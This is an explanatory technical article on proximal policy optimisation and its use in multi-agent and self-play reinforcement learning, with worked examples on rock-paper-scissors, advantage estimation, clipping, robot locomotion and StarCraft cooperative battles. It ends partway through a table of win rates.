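# Proximal policy optimisation in multi-agent settings, and the evidence from OpenAI Five and other self-play systems

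## Reinforcement learning with more than one learner

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers at OpenAI published it in 2017. PPO changes a program's behaviour in small steps, and its derivation assumes a single learner in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Engineers have nonetheless used it many times to train several learners at once, each of which is part of the others' environment. The best-known example is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the five-a-side video game Dota 2 in 2019.

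### The vocabulary, in one small game

Repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors can illustrate most of the terms. The learning program is the *agent*. Everything outside it is the *environment*, which for now includes the other player. Before each round, the agent receives an *observation*, such as both players' moves in the previous round. It then chooses an *action* (rock, paper or scissors) and receives a *reward* of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

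The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a policy, and so is "copy the opponent's last move". In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights.

An agent should care about later rounds as well as the present one, so the usual goal is to maximise the *discounted return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one round later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, a win followed by a draw and a loss gives 1 + 0 − 0.81 = 0.19. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives two equivalent interpretations of γ. It can be the weight the agent puts on the future, or 1 − γ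 can be the chance that play stops after any given round. A γ near 0 makes the agent short-sighted, which hardly matters in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who ignores past rounds, but matters a great deal in a game where a good decision is rewarded twenty minutes later.

The return varies from one run to the next through luck, so it is a noisy training signal. If the agent wins a round against an opponent it nearly always beats, the win is little evidence that its actions were better than usual. Many algorithms, including PPO, therefore train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return from a given situation. The critic makes it possible to estimate an action's *advantage*, which is the difference between how well the action does and how well the policy does on average in that situation. As Albrecht and colleagues point out, the policy alone picks the actions once training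 ends, so a critic can use information that the agent will never have.

Algorithms also differ in which experience they learn from. An *on-policy* algorithm uses only rounds that the current policy, or a very recent one, has just played, and then discards them. An *off-policy* algorithm also learns from older rounds, which it typically stores in a replay buffer and samples at random. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) instead defines an off-policy method as one that estimates the value of one policy while the agent follows another. It gives the example of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. In practice the two definitions mostly cover the same methods, because old data come from a policy that the agent no longer follows.

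Reusing past experience reduces the amount of new data a learner needs, but PPO is on-policy and reuses little. This seems to be a disadvantage in a fixed environment. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in its background section that past experience can stand in for future experience when the environment's dynamics and rewards do not change. The benefit of reuse depends on this condition, which does not hold when other agents are also learning.

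### Teams, opponents and the cases in between

With two or more agents, much depends on how their rewards are related. The simplest models are matrix games, in which the players each make one choice at the same time and a table gives their rewards.

Rock-paper-scissors is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a *cooperative* game, all the agents receive the same reward. Albrecht and colleagues describe a game where two players each choose A or B, and both get 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. Neither player has a reason to cheat, but they can still get 0 by choosing differently.

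Games with *mixed incentives* lie between these, and the standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the textbook's version, two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −5. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does (0 against −1, or −3 against −5), yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. Game theorists class such games as "general-sum", which means the players' rewards can relate in any way.

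In video games and simulated football, unlike in matrix games, play lasts for thousands of steps, the agents' joint actions change the state of the world, and each agent sees only part of that state. The same classification still applies, sometimes on two levels. Dota 2, for example, is zero-sum between teams and cooperative within each team.

### A moving target

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its average reward is the probability of scissors minus the probability of paper, or 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25. By the same arithmetic, scissors averages 0 and paper −0.25, so a competent learner will gradually play rock more often.

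But the opponent is also learning, and its natural response to more rock is to play more paper. Suppose it now plays paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Rock is now worth 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25 and the best move is scissors, even though the rules of the game haven't changed.

A learner with a long memory adapts slowly to this change. If it has stored 1,000 rounds of rock from the earlier period and 200 from the later one, its average reward for rock is (250 − 50) / 1,200, about +0.17, even though rock now loses on average. The average will not fall to zero until the agent has played rock 1,000 times against the new opponent. Albrecht and colleagues note a related problem. An agent that records only its own moves may estimate the value of rock as zero, because wins against scissors cancel losses against paper. Estimating a value for each pair of moves would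 separate the two cases.

This is *non-stationarity*: the change in an agent's environment that comes from other agents learning at the same time. It has a compact formal statement. For agent i, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action aᵢ is

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other agents, the sum runs over every combination of those actions, and the product runs over the other agents' policies πⱼ. The first factor is the rulebook, which never changes. The second changes whenever another agent updates its policy. One consequence, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes explicit, is that an agent's expected return can rise or fall while its own policy stands still.

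Other agents complicate reinforcement learning because they are learning too. An opponent that plays a fixed random mix of actions only adds noise, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues observe that ordinary single-agent algorithms are sufficient against it. A lone learner does face a mild form of the problem, because the value of a position depends on what the agent will do next, which changes as the agent improves. But its own learning is the only source of that change. With several learners, the environment changes as well, and the mathematical guarantees for single-agent algorithms no longer apply. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the known proofs of convergence for learners in games cover only restricted settings, in some cases just two agents with two actions each.

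Their chess example shows how the presence of other learners affects the choice between on-policy and off-policy learning. One agent has found a weak opening that works only because its opponent has not yet discovered the reply. Once the opponent discovers it, an off-policy learner goes on training on its stored wins and may keep playing the opening, while an on-policy learner's next batch of games is full of losses. Remedies for off-policy methods include using a smaller buffer and recording how likely the other agents' actions were at the time, so that the learner can reweight old games. PPO avoids much of the problem by discarding old data, but if all the agents update together on a fresh batch, each has adapted to opponents or partners that have just changed.

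### Self-play and how to score it

An agent learning a game needs other players, and suitable ones are hard to find once the agent is strong. *Self-play* supplies them by training the agent against or alongside current or past copies of itself. Some of the literature uses the term more loosely, for any setting in which all the agents run the same learning algorithm. Albrecht and colleagues separate the two senses and trace the stricter one to TD-Gammon, a 1990s program that reached champion level at backgammon by playing itself. Learning can be much faster with self-play in the stricter sense because every copy's experience trains a single network, but the roles must be symmetrical enough for one policy to fill them all.

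Playing only the newest copy guarantees an evenly matched opponent, but the agent may forget how to beat styles it no longer meets. Many systems therefore draw training opponents from an *opponent pool*, a stored set of policies that are usually past versions of the agent. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the common rules for choosing an opponent, which are to always take the latest version, to sample evenly from all or recent versions, or to favour the policies that the current agent has most trouble beating. Always taking the latest version works well, they write, when the game is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In a *non-transitive* game such as rock-paper-scissors, the same rule can leave the agent cycling through the same strategies.

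An agent's win over a recent version of itself is weak evidence that self-play has worked if the versions are cycling, so that each beats the one before it but may lose to an older one. Game theory offers a better measure.

A *best response* is a policy with the highest average score against a given fixed opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to "always rock" is "always paper", which wins every round. There can be more than one best response. Against an opponent who picks each move at random with equal probability, any move is equally likely to win, draw or lose, so every policy averages zero and is a best response.

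A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own. The only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is for both players to mix the three moves evenly. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma (played once), and the game of matching A or B has three: both choose A, both choose B, or both toss a coin, which earns them 5 on average instead of 10. In two-player zero-sum games, however, an equilibrium policy secures the best result that a player can guarantee against any opponent.

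*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of policies (π₁, π₂) as

[max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)] / 2,

where J is player 1's expected return, the maximum runs over everything player 1 could do against π₂, and the minimum runs over everything player 2 could do against π₁. It is what a worst-case opponent would win on average if it took each seat half the time. For rock-paper-scissors, with the same policy in both seats, the sums are short:

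| Policy | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always paper | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | Always paper | 0.25 |
| Each move a third of the time | Anything | 0 |

An opponent can win at most 1 point per round, so a policy that always plays rock, or always makes any other single move, is as exploitable as a policy can be. Some algorithms that learn only the values of actions can't represent a random mix of moves, which makes them unsuitable for games like this one. PPO trains a policy that outputs probabilities, so it can at least represent the right mix.

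A strategy with zero exploitability is guaranteed not to lose on average, but it may not win by much. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move equally often only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round. Rudolph and colleagues argue that this difference tends not to matter much in complex games, since even strategies with low but positive exploitability usually win reliably. The greater difficulty is that measuring exploitability requires finding the best response, which is easy in a game with three moves but infeasible to do exactly in a game the size of Dota 2.

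### Why the obvious approach should fail, and often doesn't

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent uses a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that independent learners may fail to converge in theory, outside a few special settings, but can still perform well enough in practice.

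A single central learner could choose every agent's actions, which would remove the moving-target problem, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three agents with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and five have 7,776. Albrecht and colleagues compared central and independent Q-learning on a small grid where two agents collect two items, one of which takes both agents to lift. Both approaches reached the same optimal 13-step plan. The independent learners learned faster because each had 6 actions to explore in any state, while the central learner had 36.

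That task was cooperative and forgiving, and zero-sum games should be harder. Rudolph and colleagues grant that policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and adjust a policy directly to increase its expected return, generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in self-play instead of settling at an equilibrium. Yet across 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, they found that algorithms built specifically for such games did not outperform PPO and its close relatives when these were properly tuned.

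It is unclear why PPO, which was derived for a fixed environment, works as often as it does among other learners, and where it stops working. Part of the answer may be that PPO keeps each new policy close to the last one, so the other learners have to adapt to an agent that changes more slowly.

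## How PPO updates a policy and why it is used for continuous control

PPO keeps each new policy close to the last through the objective that it maximises. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, described a loop of four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, usually in several copies of the environment at once, and record every observation, action and reward.
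2. Estimate the advantage of each recorded action with the help of the critic.
3. Go through the batch several times in small random portions. Make actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, within limits, and train the critic on the same data.
4. Discard the batch and start again with the new policy.

PPO can make several updates from each batch of data, whereas REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm, makes one and then needs fresh data because the update has changed the policy that generated the batch. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains, PPO corrects for the change in policy using the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. This correction is reliable only while the old and new policies are similar, so PPO limits the change and discards the batch after those updates.

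### Estimating advantages

PPO has to judge each action from a single run, in which luck and later actions also affect the return. It usually does this with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed two years before PPO appeared. GAE starts from the critic's one-step prediction error,

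δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where V(s) is the return that the critic predicts from state s. If δₜ is positive, the step went better than the critic had predicted. The advantage estimate is this error plus all the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. The critic predicts a return of 10 both before and after the first step, so δ₀ = 1 + 9.9 − 10 = 0.9. On the second step the robot stumbles and the prediction drops to 6, so δ₁ = 1 + 5.94 − 10 = −3.06. If the recording stops there, the first action's advantage is 0.9 + 0.9405 × (−3.06), or about −1.98. The advantage is negative even though δ₀ is positive, because GAE also counts most of the penalty for the stumble, weighted by γλ = 0.9405.

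The parameter λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the penalty is passed back to earlier steps. With λ = 0 the estimate is just δ₀ = 0.9, which has little noise but is wrong whenever the critic is wrong. With λ = 1 it is −2.13, which equals the rewards the robot collected plus the critic's prediction at the cut-off, minus its prediction at the start. Over a complete run, errors in the critic cannot bias the λ = 1 estimate, but every random event adds noise to it, including any random choices by other players. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as the worse problem, since more data will average out noise but not bias. Even so, they found that intermediate values of λ worked best, and 0.95 is a common setting.

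### The clipped objective

Let ρₜ be the probability ratio, π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ). PPO maximises the average over the batch of

min[ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ],

where the clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. The usual ε is 0.2. For an action that had a probability of 0.20 when the policy collected the data, the clip range therefore runs from 0.16 to 0.24. The table works out the objective for new probabilities outside this range:

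| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the probability |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the probability |

In the first row, the action was good and has already become much more likely. The objective is flat at 1.2, so raising the probability further doesn't increase it. In the second row, a bad action has become more likely, perhaps as a side effect of changes elsewhere in the network. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move too far in the right direction, but still lets the update correct a move in the wrong one.

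The full objective has two more terms:

clipped objective − c₁(V(sₜ) − Vₜᵗᵃʳᵍᵉᵗ)² + c₂S.

The first extra term is the critic loss, the squared gap between the critic's prediction and the return estimated from the batch. The second is the entropy bonus, in which S = −Σ π(a | sₜ) log π(a | sₜ), summed over the actions. S is 0 for a policy that always picks the same action and about 1.39 for one that picks evenly among four, so the bonus makes the policy narrow onto one action more slowly. The bonus is usually small. For robots learning to walk, *Mind the Phase* (2026) lists entropy weights c₂ from 0.0025 to 0.01 and critic weights c₁ of 0.5 or 1. The robot benchmarks in the 2017 paper had no entropy bonus.

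### Why the ratio can leave the clip range

Even with clipping, an action's probability can change by more than 20% per batch. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every ratio equals 1 at the start of step 3, where clipping has no effect, so the first update is the same as it would be without clipping. Its size depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. A large update can move a ratio from 1 to 1.5. If the advantage is positive, that sample's gradient is then zero, so the sample does not push the ratio back.

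The network also uses the same weights for every state, so an update that raises an action's probability in one state can raise it in another where clipping has already set the gradient to zero. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, the largest probability ratios repeatedly exceeded 1 + ε, although the average change in the policy stayed small. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that clipping only discourages large changes to the probabilities of sampled actions, and that PPO can still fail if the advantages are wrong or the learner makes too many passes over old data.

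### The theory behind small steps

The reason for small steps comes from an earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derived from a bound on how much an update can hurt. The difficulty is that advantages describe the old policy in the states that the old policy visits, while a new policy will visit different ones. An estimate L(π_new) of the new policy's return that ignores this shift is accurate for tiny changes and gets worse as the change grows. The theorem limits the error:

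J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − [4Mγ / (1 − γ)²] α².

J is the true expected return, and M is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The size of the policy change, α, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities, measured in the state where that sum is largest. The estimated gain grows roughly in proportion to α and the penalty grows with α², so a small enough step in a direction where the estimated gain is positive is certain to increase J.

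The guarantee applies only to very small policy changes. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 39,600Mα², while the estimated gain is at most 200Mα, so the guarantee fails once α exceeds about 0.005, or half a percentage point of probability. PPO's clip range allows an action's probability to rise from 0.20 to 0.24, a change of 0.04, which is eight times that limit. PPO is based on the idea behind the bound, but its updates go well beyond the range where the guarantee holds. The proof also covers only a single learner.

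TRPO takes larger steps than the theorem supports. It replaces the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new policies. Enforcing the limit requires information about the curvature of the KL divergence, which adds computation and makes TRPO awkward to combine with some network designs. PPO needs only first-order gradients, and the 2017 paper describes it as a change of a few lines to a basic policy-gradient program.

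### Robots with many joints

In continuous control, an action is a list of real numbers, such as a torque for each joint of a robot. Q-learning would have to find the highest-valued action at every step, which is easy with three possible actions but hard with ten joints. Even if each joint had only five torque settings, there would be 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. PPO avoids this search because its policy network outputs the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for each joint, and the agent draws its torques at random from these distributions. Many current systems output target joint positions instead of torques, but the method is the same.

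With continuous actions, the probability ratio is a ratio of probability densities. Suppose the policy draws a joint's torque from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, the agent samples 0.2, and the result is good. Moving the mean to 0.04 multiplies the density at 0.2 by 1.20, which reaches the upper clip limit. With several joints, the overall ratio is the product of the separate ratios, so if the densities for ten joints each rise by 2%, the overall ratio is 1.22.

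Off-policy methods for continuous control avoid the search in another way, by training a policy network to follow the slope of the critic's value estimates towards better actions. Unlike PPO, which uses only the values, these methods also need the slope to be accurate, and *FERPO* (2026) notes that accurate values do not guarantee accurate slopes.

PPO also suits simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on one graphics processor. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trained legged robots with PPO in 8,192 simulated environments. Each robot contributed 24 steps per iteration, less than half a second of movement, but together they produced a batch of 196,608 steps. PPO made 20 updates from each batch and then discarded it. A full run of 800 iterations used 36 days of simulated robot time. Discarding that much experience would be impractical on a physical robot, but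 a simulator can quickly generate more.

### The 2017 benchmarks

The original evidence for PPO came from a small experiment. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with one million steps of training and three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because one task ended far below the random policy.

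PPO beat TRPO and several other on-policy methods on almost all the robot tasks. The results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. PPO had the highest average score over all of training in 30 games, against 18 for ACER, a more complicated method that reuses stored experience. But ACER had the highest score at the end of training in 28 games, against 19 for PPO.

### The challenge from off-policy methods

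A year later, *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced an off-policy method of the same name (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer and maximises a combination of reward and the policy's randomness. The paper reported better results than PPO. On a physical robot, SAC would be the better choice because it needs less new data.

In simulation, wall-clock time matters more than the number of steps, and for years PPO trained policies faster than off-policy methods. Those methods needed many updates per step and were often unstable with thousands of parallel environments. Since 2025, several groups have largely overcome these problems. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained TD3, an existing off-policy algorithm, with parallel simulation, very large batches of 32,768 samples and a critic that predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average. It learned humanoid walking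 faster than PPO in two widely used simulators, especially on rough ground. A follow-up, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), used FastTD3 and a similar version of SAC to train two humanoid models on a single consumer graphics card in 15 minutes. PPO was much slower, and it struggled when the simulator pushed the robots hard every one to three seconds.

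In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared PPO with their version of SAC. FlashSAC was only slightly ahead on 15 tasks with few joints, such as four-legged walking and moving objects with a gripper. It was well ahead on ten tasks with humanoids or many-fingered hands, although PPO had four times as many steps and about three times the computation. A physical Unitree G1 humanoid walked stably after about 20 minutes of simulated training with FlashSAC, compared with about three hours for PPO. Climbing stairs took four hours of training with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO. Both methods used the same rewards in these two tests. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO's fresh data cover too narrow a range of situations when there are many joints, whereas SAC's buffer holds the experience of many past policies.

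Sabatini and colleagues, by contrast, found that SAC took more wall-clock time than PPO and varied more between runs. Their SAC made 200 updates for every 20 of PPO's and used larger networks. With a few modifications, it matched PPO's returns on all seven legged robots and exceeded them on the humanoids, using rewards that engineers had designed for PPO. Five of the seven robots had four legs and only 12 joints to control, so most of the test used the kind of robot on which FlashSAC also had little advantage.

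Rewards complicate all such comparisons. In the first FastTD3 paper, a robot trained with PPO walked naturally, but one trained with FastTD3 on the same reward moved its arms abruptly. After the team retuned the reward for FastTD3, the FastTD3 robot walked smoothly and the PPO robot walked too slowly to be useful. Engineers have spent years adjusting rewards until PPO behaved well, which gives PPO an advantage that doesn't come from the algorithm itself.

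PPO remains the default. *QTOP* (November 2026) describes it as the most common choice for most tasks in massively parallel simulation and as dominant in training humanoids to copy recorded human motion. This is partly because many robot-learning libraries support only PPO, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) gives accessibility as its reason for using it. PPO also faces competition from other on-policy methods, such as *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), which learns the value of each action from fresh data and updates the policy by following the slope of that value, making the updates less noisy. PPO is still hard to beat on four-legged robots, but the best off-policy methods are now faster and often better on humanoids and robotic hands. However, all these comparisons involve one learner in a fixed simulator, where old data stay valid.

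### How much is due to the details

PPO's reputation rests partly on things that are not in its formula. Engstrom and colleagues examined OpenAI's standard PPO program and listed nine additions that the 2017 paper mentions briefly or not at all. Among them are dividing rewards by a running measure of their spread, rescaling observations, lowering the learning rate over time and starting the networks from specially scaled weights. The team then trained PPO and TRPO with and without these additions, and PPO with the additions but no clipping. The table gives average rewards on three simulated bodies, with at least 80 trained agents behind each figure:

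| Version | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| Additions, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On every body, the largest effect of the additions was greater than the largest effect of switching between PPO and TRPO. With the additions, TRPO beat PPO on the humanoid. PPO without clipping did better than PPO without the additions, which seems to contradict the score of −0.39 in the 2017 paper. Tuning probably explains most of the difference, because all the versions shared the same settings in 2017, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for each. They chose policy learning rates for unclipped PPO that were four to eight times lower than for standard PPO. Small steps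 can keep a policy close to the previous one without clipping, so clipping may be most useful as protection against a learning rate that is too high.

Later robot-learning software makes its own additions to PPO. The program that Sabatini and colleagues used adapts its learning rate during training, and they give SAC's lack of an equivalent as one reason it is slower. When a run ends because of the simulator's time limit rather than a fall, the program also uses the critic's prediction in place of the missing future reward, so the robot does not learn that walking for a long time ends badly. Results reported for PPO therefore depend on the particular program and its settings.

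### When the network stops learning

When an agent learns alone, its training data also shift as its policy improves and it reaches new states. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found that PPO's networks can deteriorate under this shift until the policy collapses. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated bodies and tracked the feature rank of the policy network, roughly the number of independent signals in its last hidden layer. The rank fell in five of the six games and on all four bodies with at least one of the two types of neuron they tried. Performance eventually collapsed in three games and on three bodies. Extra passes over each batch made the collapse happen sooner.

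A collapsed policy had the same action probabilities in every state, because most of the neurons in the last hidden layer had stopped responding to the input. The policy was still highly random, so measuring entropy alone would not have revealed the problem. The network had also lost much of its ability to learn new targets, so the policy did not recover with further training.

Clipping ought to prevent such a large change, but it fails when the network no longer represents different states distinctly. Moalla and colleagues show this with a toy network that has one working neuron. Suppose the neuron's output is 1 in state x and 2 in state y, and the policy starts by choosing evenly between two actions in both. If the first action has a positive advantage in both states, clipping should stop its probability at 0.60, which is 1.2 times its starting value. But by the time updates have raised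 it to 0.60 in x, the same weights give 0.69 in y, a ratio of 1.38. The samples from y stopped contributing to the updates at a ratio of 1.2, but the updates from x kept raising the probability in y as well. In a healthy network, the two states would activate different neurons and interfere much less.

To prevent the collapses, the team added a penalty on changes in the signals feeding the last hidden layer, which in effect extends the trust region to the inside of the network. The penalty removed the collapses in the two Atari games where they report the clearest effect. Their networks were small and lacked normalisation layers, which are commonly used to stabilise training, so larger modern networks may be less fragile.

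Later work has found related failures when the environment itself changes. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained PPO to choose video quality as internet speeds changed, and found that a growing share of neurons in both the policy and the critic became inactive. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), PPO performed poorly despite its clipping when the physics of a simulation gradually changed.

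There is less agreement about the cause. *Local Guidance, Global Impact* (2026) attributes collapse in changing environments more to poor exploration near the current policy than to network capacity or the clip range. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the loss of learning ability to a shrinking standard deviation in PPO's Gaussian policies, which leaves the agent trying almost nothing new. Moalla and colleagues saw nearly the opposite, a policy with high randomness. The difference may be partly because the second paper uses one standard deviation for all states, while in the main robot experiments of Moalla and colleagues the network set it separately for each state. PPO may also have more than one way to collapse. Switching to off-policy methods does not avoid the problem, since researchers first documented the loss of feature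 rank in them, and *FastDSAC* (2026) warns that the large batches and frequent updates of the new fast versions can also erode a network's ability to learn.

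## PPO in cooperative teams: independent and centralised critics

The agents in a cooperative team share one reward, so each can run PPO with that reward as its own. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two versions that differ only in the critic's inputs. In independent PPO (IPPO), the critic predicts the team's return from one agent's observations. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), a centralised critic also receives information that the agent lacks, such as the positions of distant teammates.

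In both versions the policy sees only local observations, so even a MAPPO team can act without central information after training. Researchers call this "centralised training with decentralised execution".

Agents with the same kinds of observations and actions usually share parameters, so one policy network controls them all. They can still behave differently because their inputs differ. *GARDEN* (2026), which uses MAPPO for simulated battles, has a typical design. Its policy network receives a unit's identity, its local observation and the time left, while its critic receives the state of the whole battle.

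### One update for three agents

Suppose three soldiers share a policy network and fight an enemy squad in a simulator, which runs eight battles of 100 steps each. One update then goes as follows:

1. At each step, the policy network takes each soldier's observation in turn and outputs that soldier's action probabilities. The program draws one action per soldier, and the simulator carries out all three together and returns a single team reward.
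2. The critic predicts the team's future return once for each soldier, from local information in IPPO and from global information in MAPPO. GAE combines these predictions with the team reward to give each soldier an advantage at each step.
3. The program pools the 8 × 100 × 3 = 2,400 samples. Each sample has its own probability ratio, which compares one soldier's new and old action probabilities and ignores the other two soldiers.
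4. PPO clips each ratio separately, updates the shared policy and the critic on the pooled samples several times, and discards the batch.

The program maximises the same policy objective as for a single agent, averaged over agents as well as steps.

The choice of critic affects the advantages. Suppose soldier 1 can see that an enemy is nearly dead, but soldier 3, behind a hill, cannot. The enemy dies and the team earns a reward of 2. With local critics and γ = 0.99, the predicted return for soldier 1 might fall from 12 to 10, giving a one-step error of 2 + 9.9 − 12 = −0.1. The prediction for soldier 3 might stay at 10, giving 2 + 9.9 − 10 = +1.9. PPO would then reinforce whatever soldier 3 was doing behind the hill. Such errors average out over many battles, but they add noise. A centralised critic that receives the enemy's health as input would account for the likely kill in its predictions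 for all three soldiers and avoid this error.

Even a perfect centralised critic of this kind doesn't show whose actions led to the reward. If the kill is a lucky surprise, all three soldiers get a positive advantage, including one who was walking away. This is the *credit assignment* problem, and IPPO and MAPPO address it only by averaging over a lot of data.

### Why researchers expected this to fail

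One theoretical objection to independent learning was non-stationarity. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives another, that an agent can't always tell a chance event in the environment from a teammate trying something new. Earlier independent learners had often been unstable or had settled on poor policies.

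PPO also had a reputation for wasting data. Most academic work on teams therefore used off-policy methods such as QMix, which learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team. The combined value never falls when one agent's value rises, so each agent can pick its own highest-valued action.

That restriction causes a problem when an action is good only if a teammate joins in. Suppose two soldiers earn 10 if both attack, −10 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If soldier 2 attacks a quarter of the time, attacking earns soldier 1 an average of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5, while staying back earns −2.5. Soldier 1 learns to stay back, although attacking together is the best plan. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that IPPO is also prone to this error in principle, but saw no sign of it in the StarCraft battles they used.

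### The results that changed opinion

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit with a limited field of view, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Many maps are named after the armies in them. On 6h_vs_8z, for example, six hydralisks fight eight zealots.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO on 16 of these maps with little tuning. It clearly beat QMix on three of the hard ones. It also beat the scores another group had reported for an early version of MAPPO, by 80% to 0% on the corridor map and by 60% to 9% on 6h_vs_8z. When the team gave its own critics the full state of the battle, performance fell substantially on several hard maps.

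Without clipping, IPPO did badly on all six maps in that test, and lowering the learning rate did not make up the difference. Engstrom and colleagues had found that, for a single learner, retuned PPO without clipping could do nearly as well as PPO with it. Clipping may therefore matter more when teammates are learning too, although a wider search of settings might have narrowed the gap on StarCraft.

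Yu and colleagues ran a broader study, covering StarCraft, simple worlds of moving particles, Google Research Football and the card game Hanabi. They tuned QMix and another off-policy method, MADDPG, over grids of settings as large as those for PPO. All experiments ran on a desktop machine with one graphics card, whereas the best-known earlier successes of on-policy learning in games had used tens of thousands of processor cores.

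The table gives median win rates over six training runs on some of the harder StarCraft maps. RODE is a value-based method that assigns roles to agents. Its scores come from an earlier paper, so the table also gives MAPPO's result after the same number of steps as RODE.

| Map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMix | MAPPO, equal steps | RODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 88% | 84% | 9% | 78% | 78% |
| corridor | 100% | 98% | 84% | 94% | 66% |
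| 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 70% | 39% | 94% | 97% |
| MMM2 | 91% | 87% | 88% | 52% | 90% |
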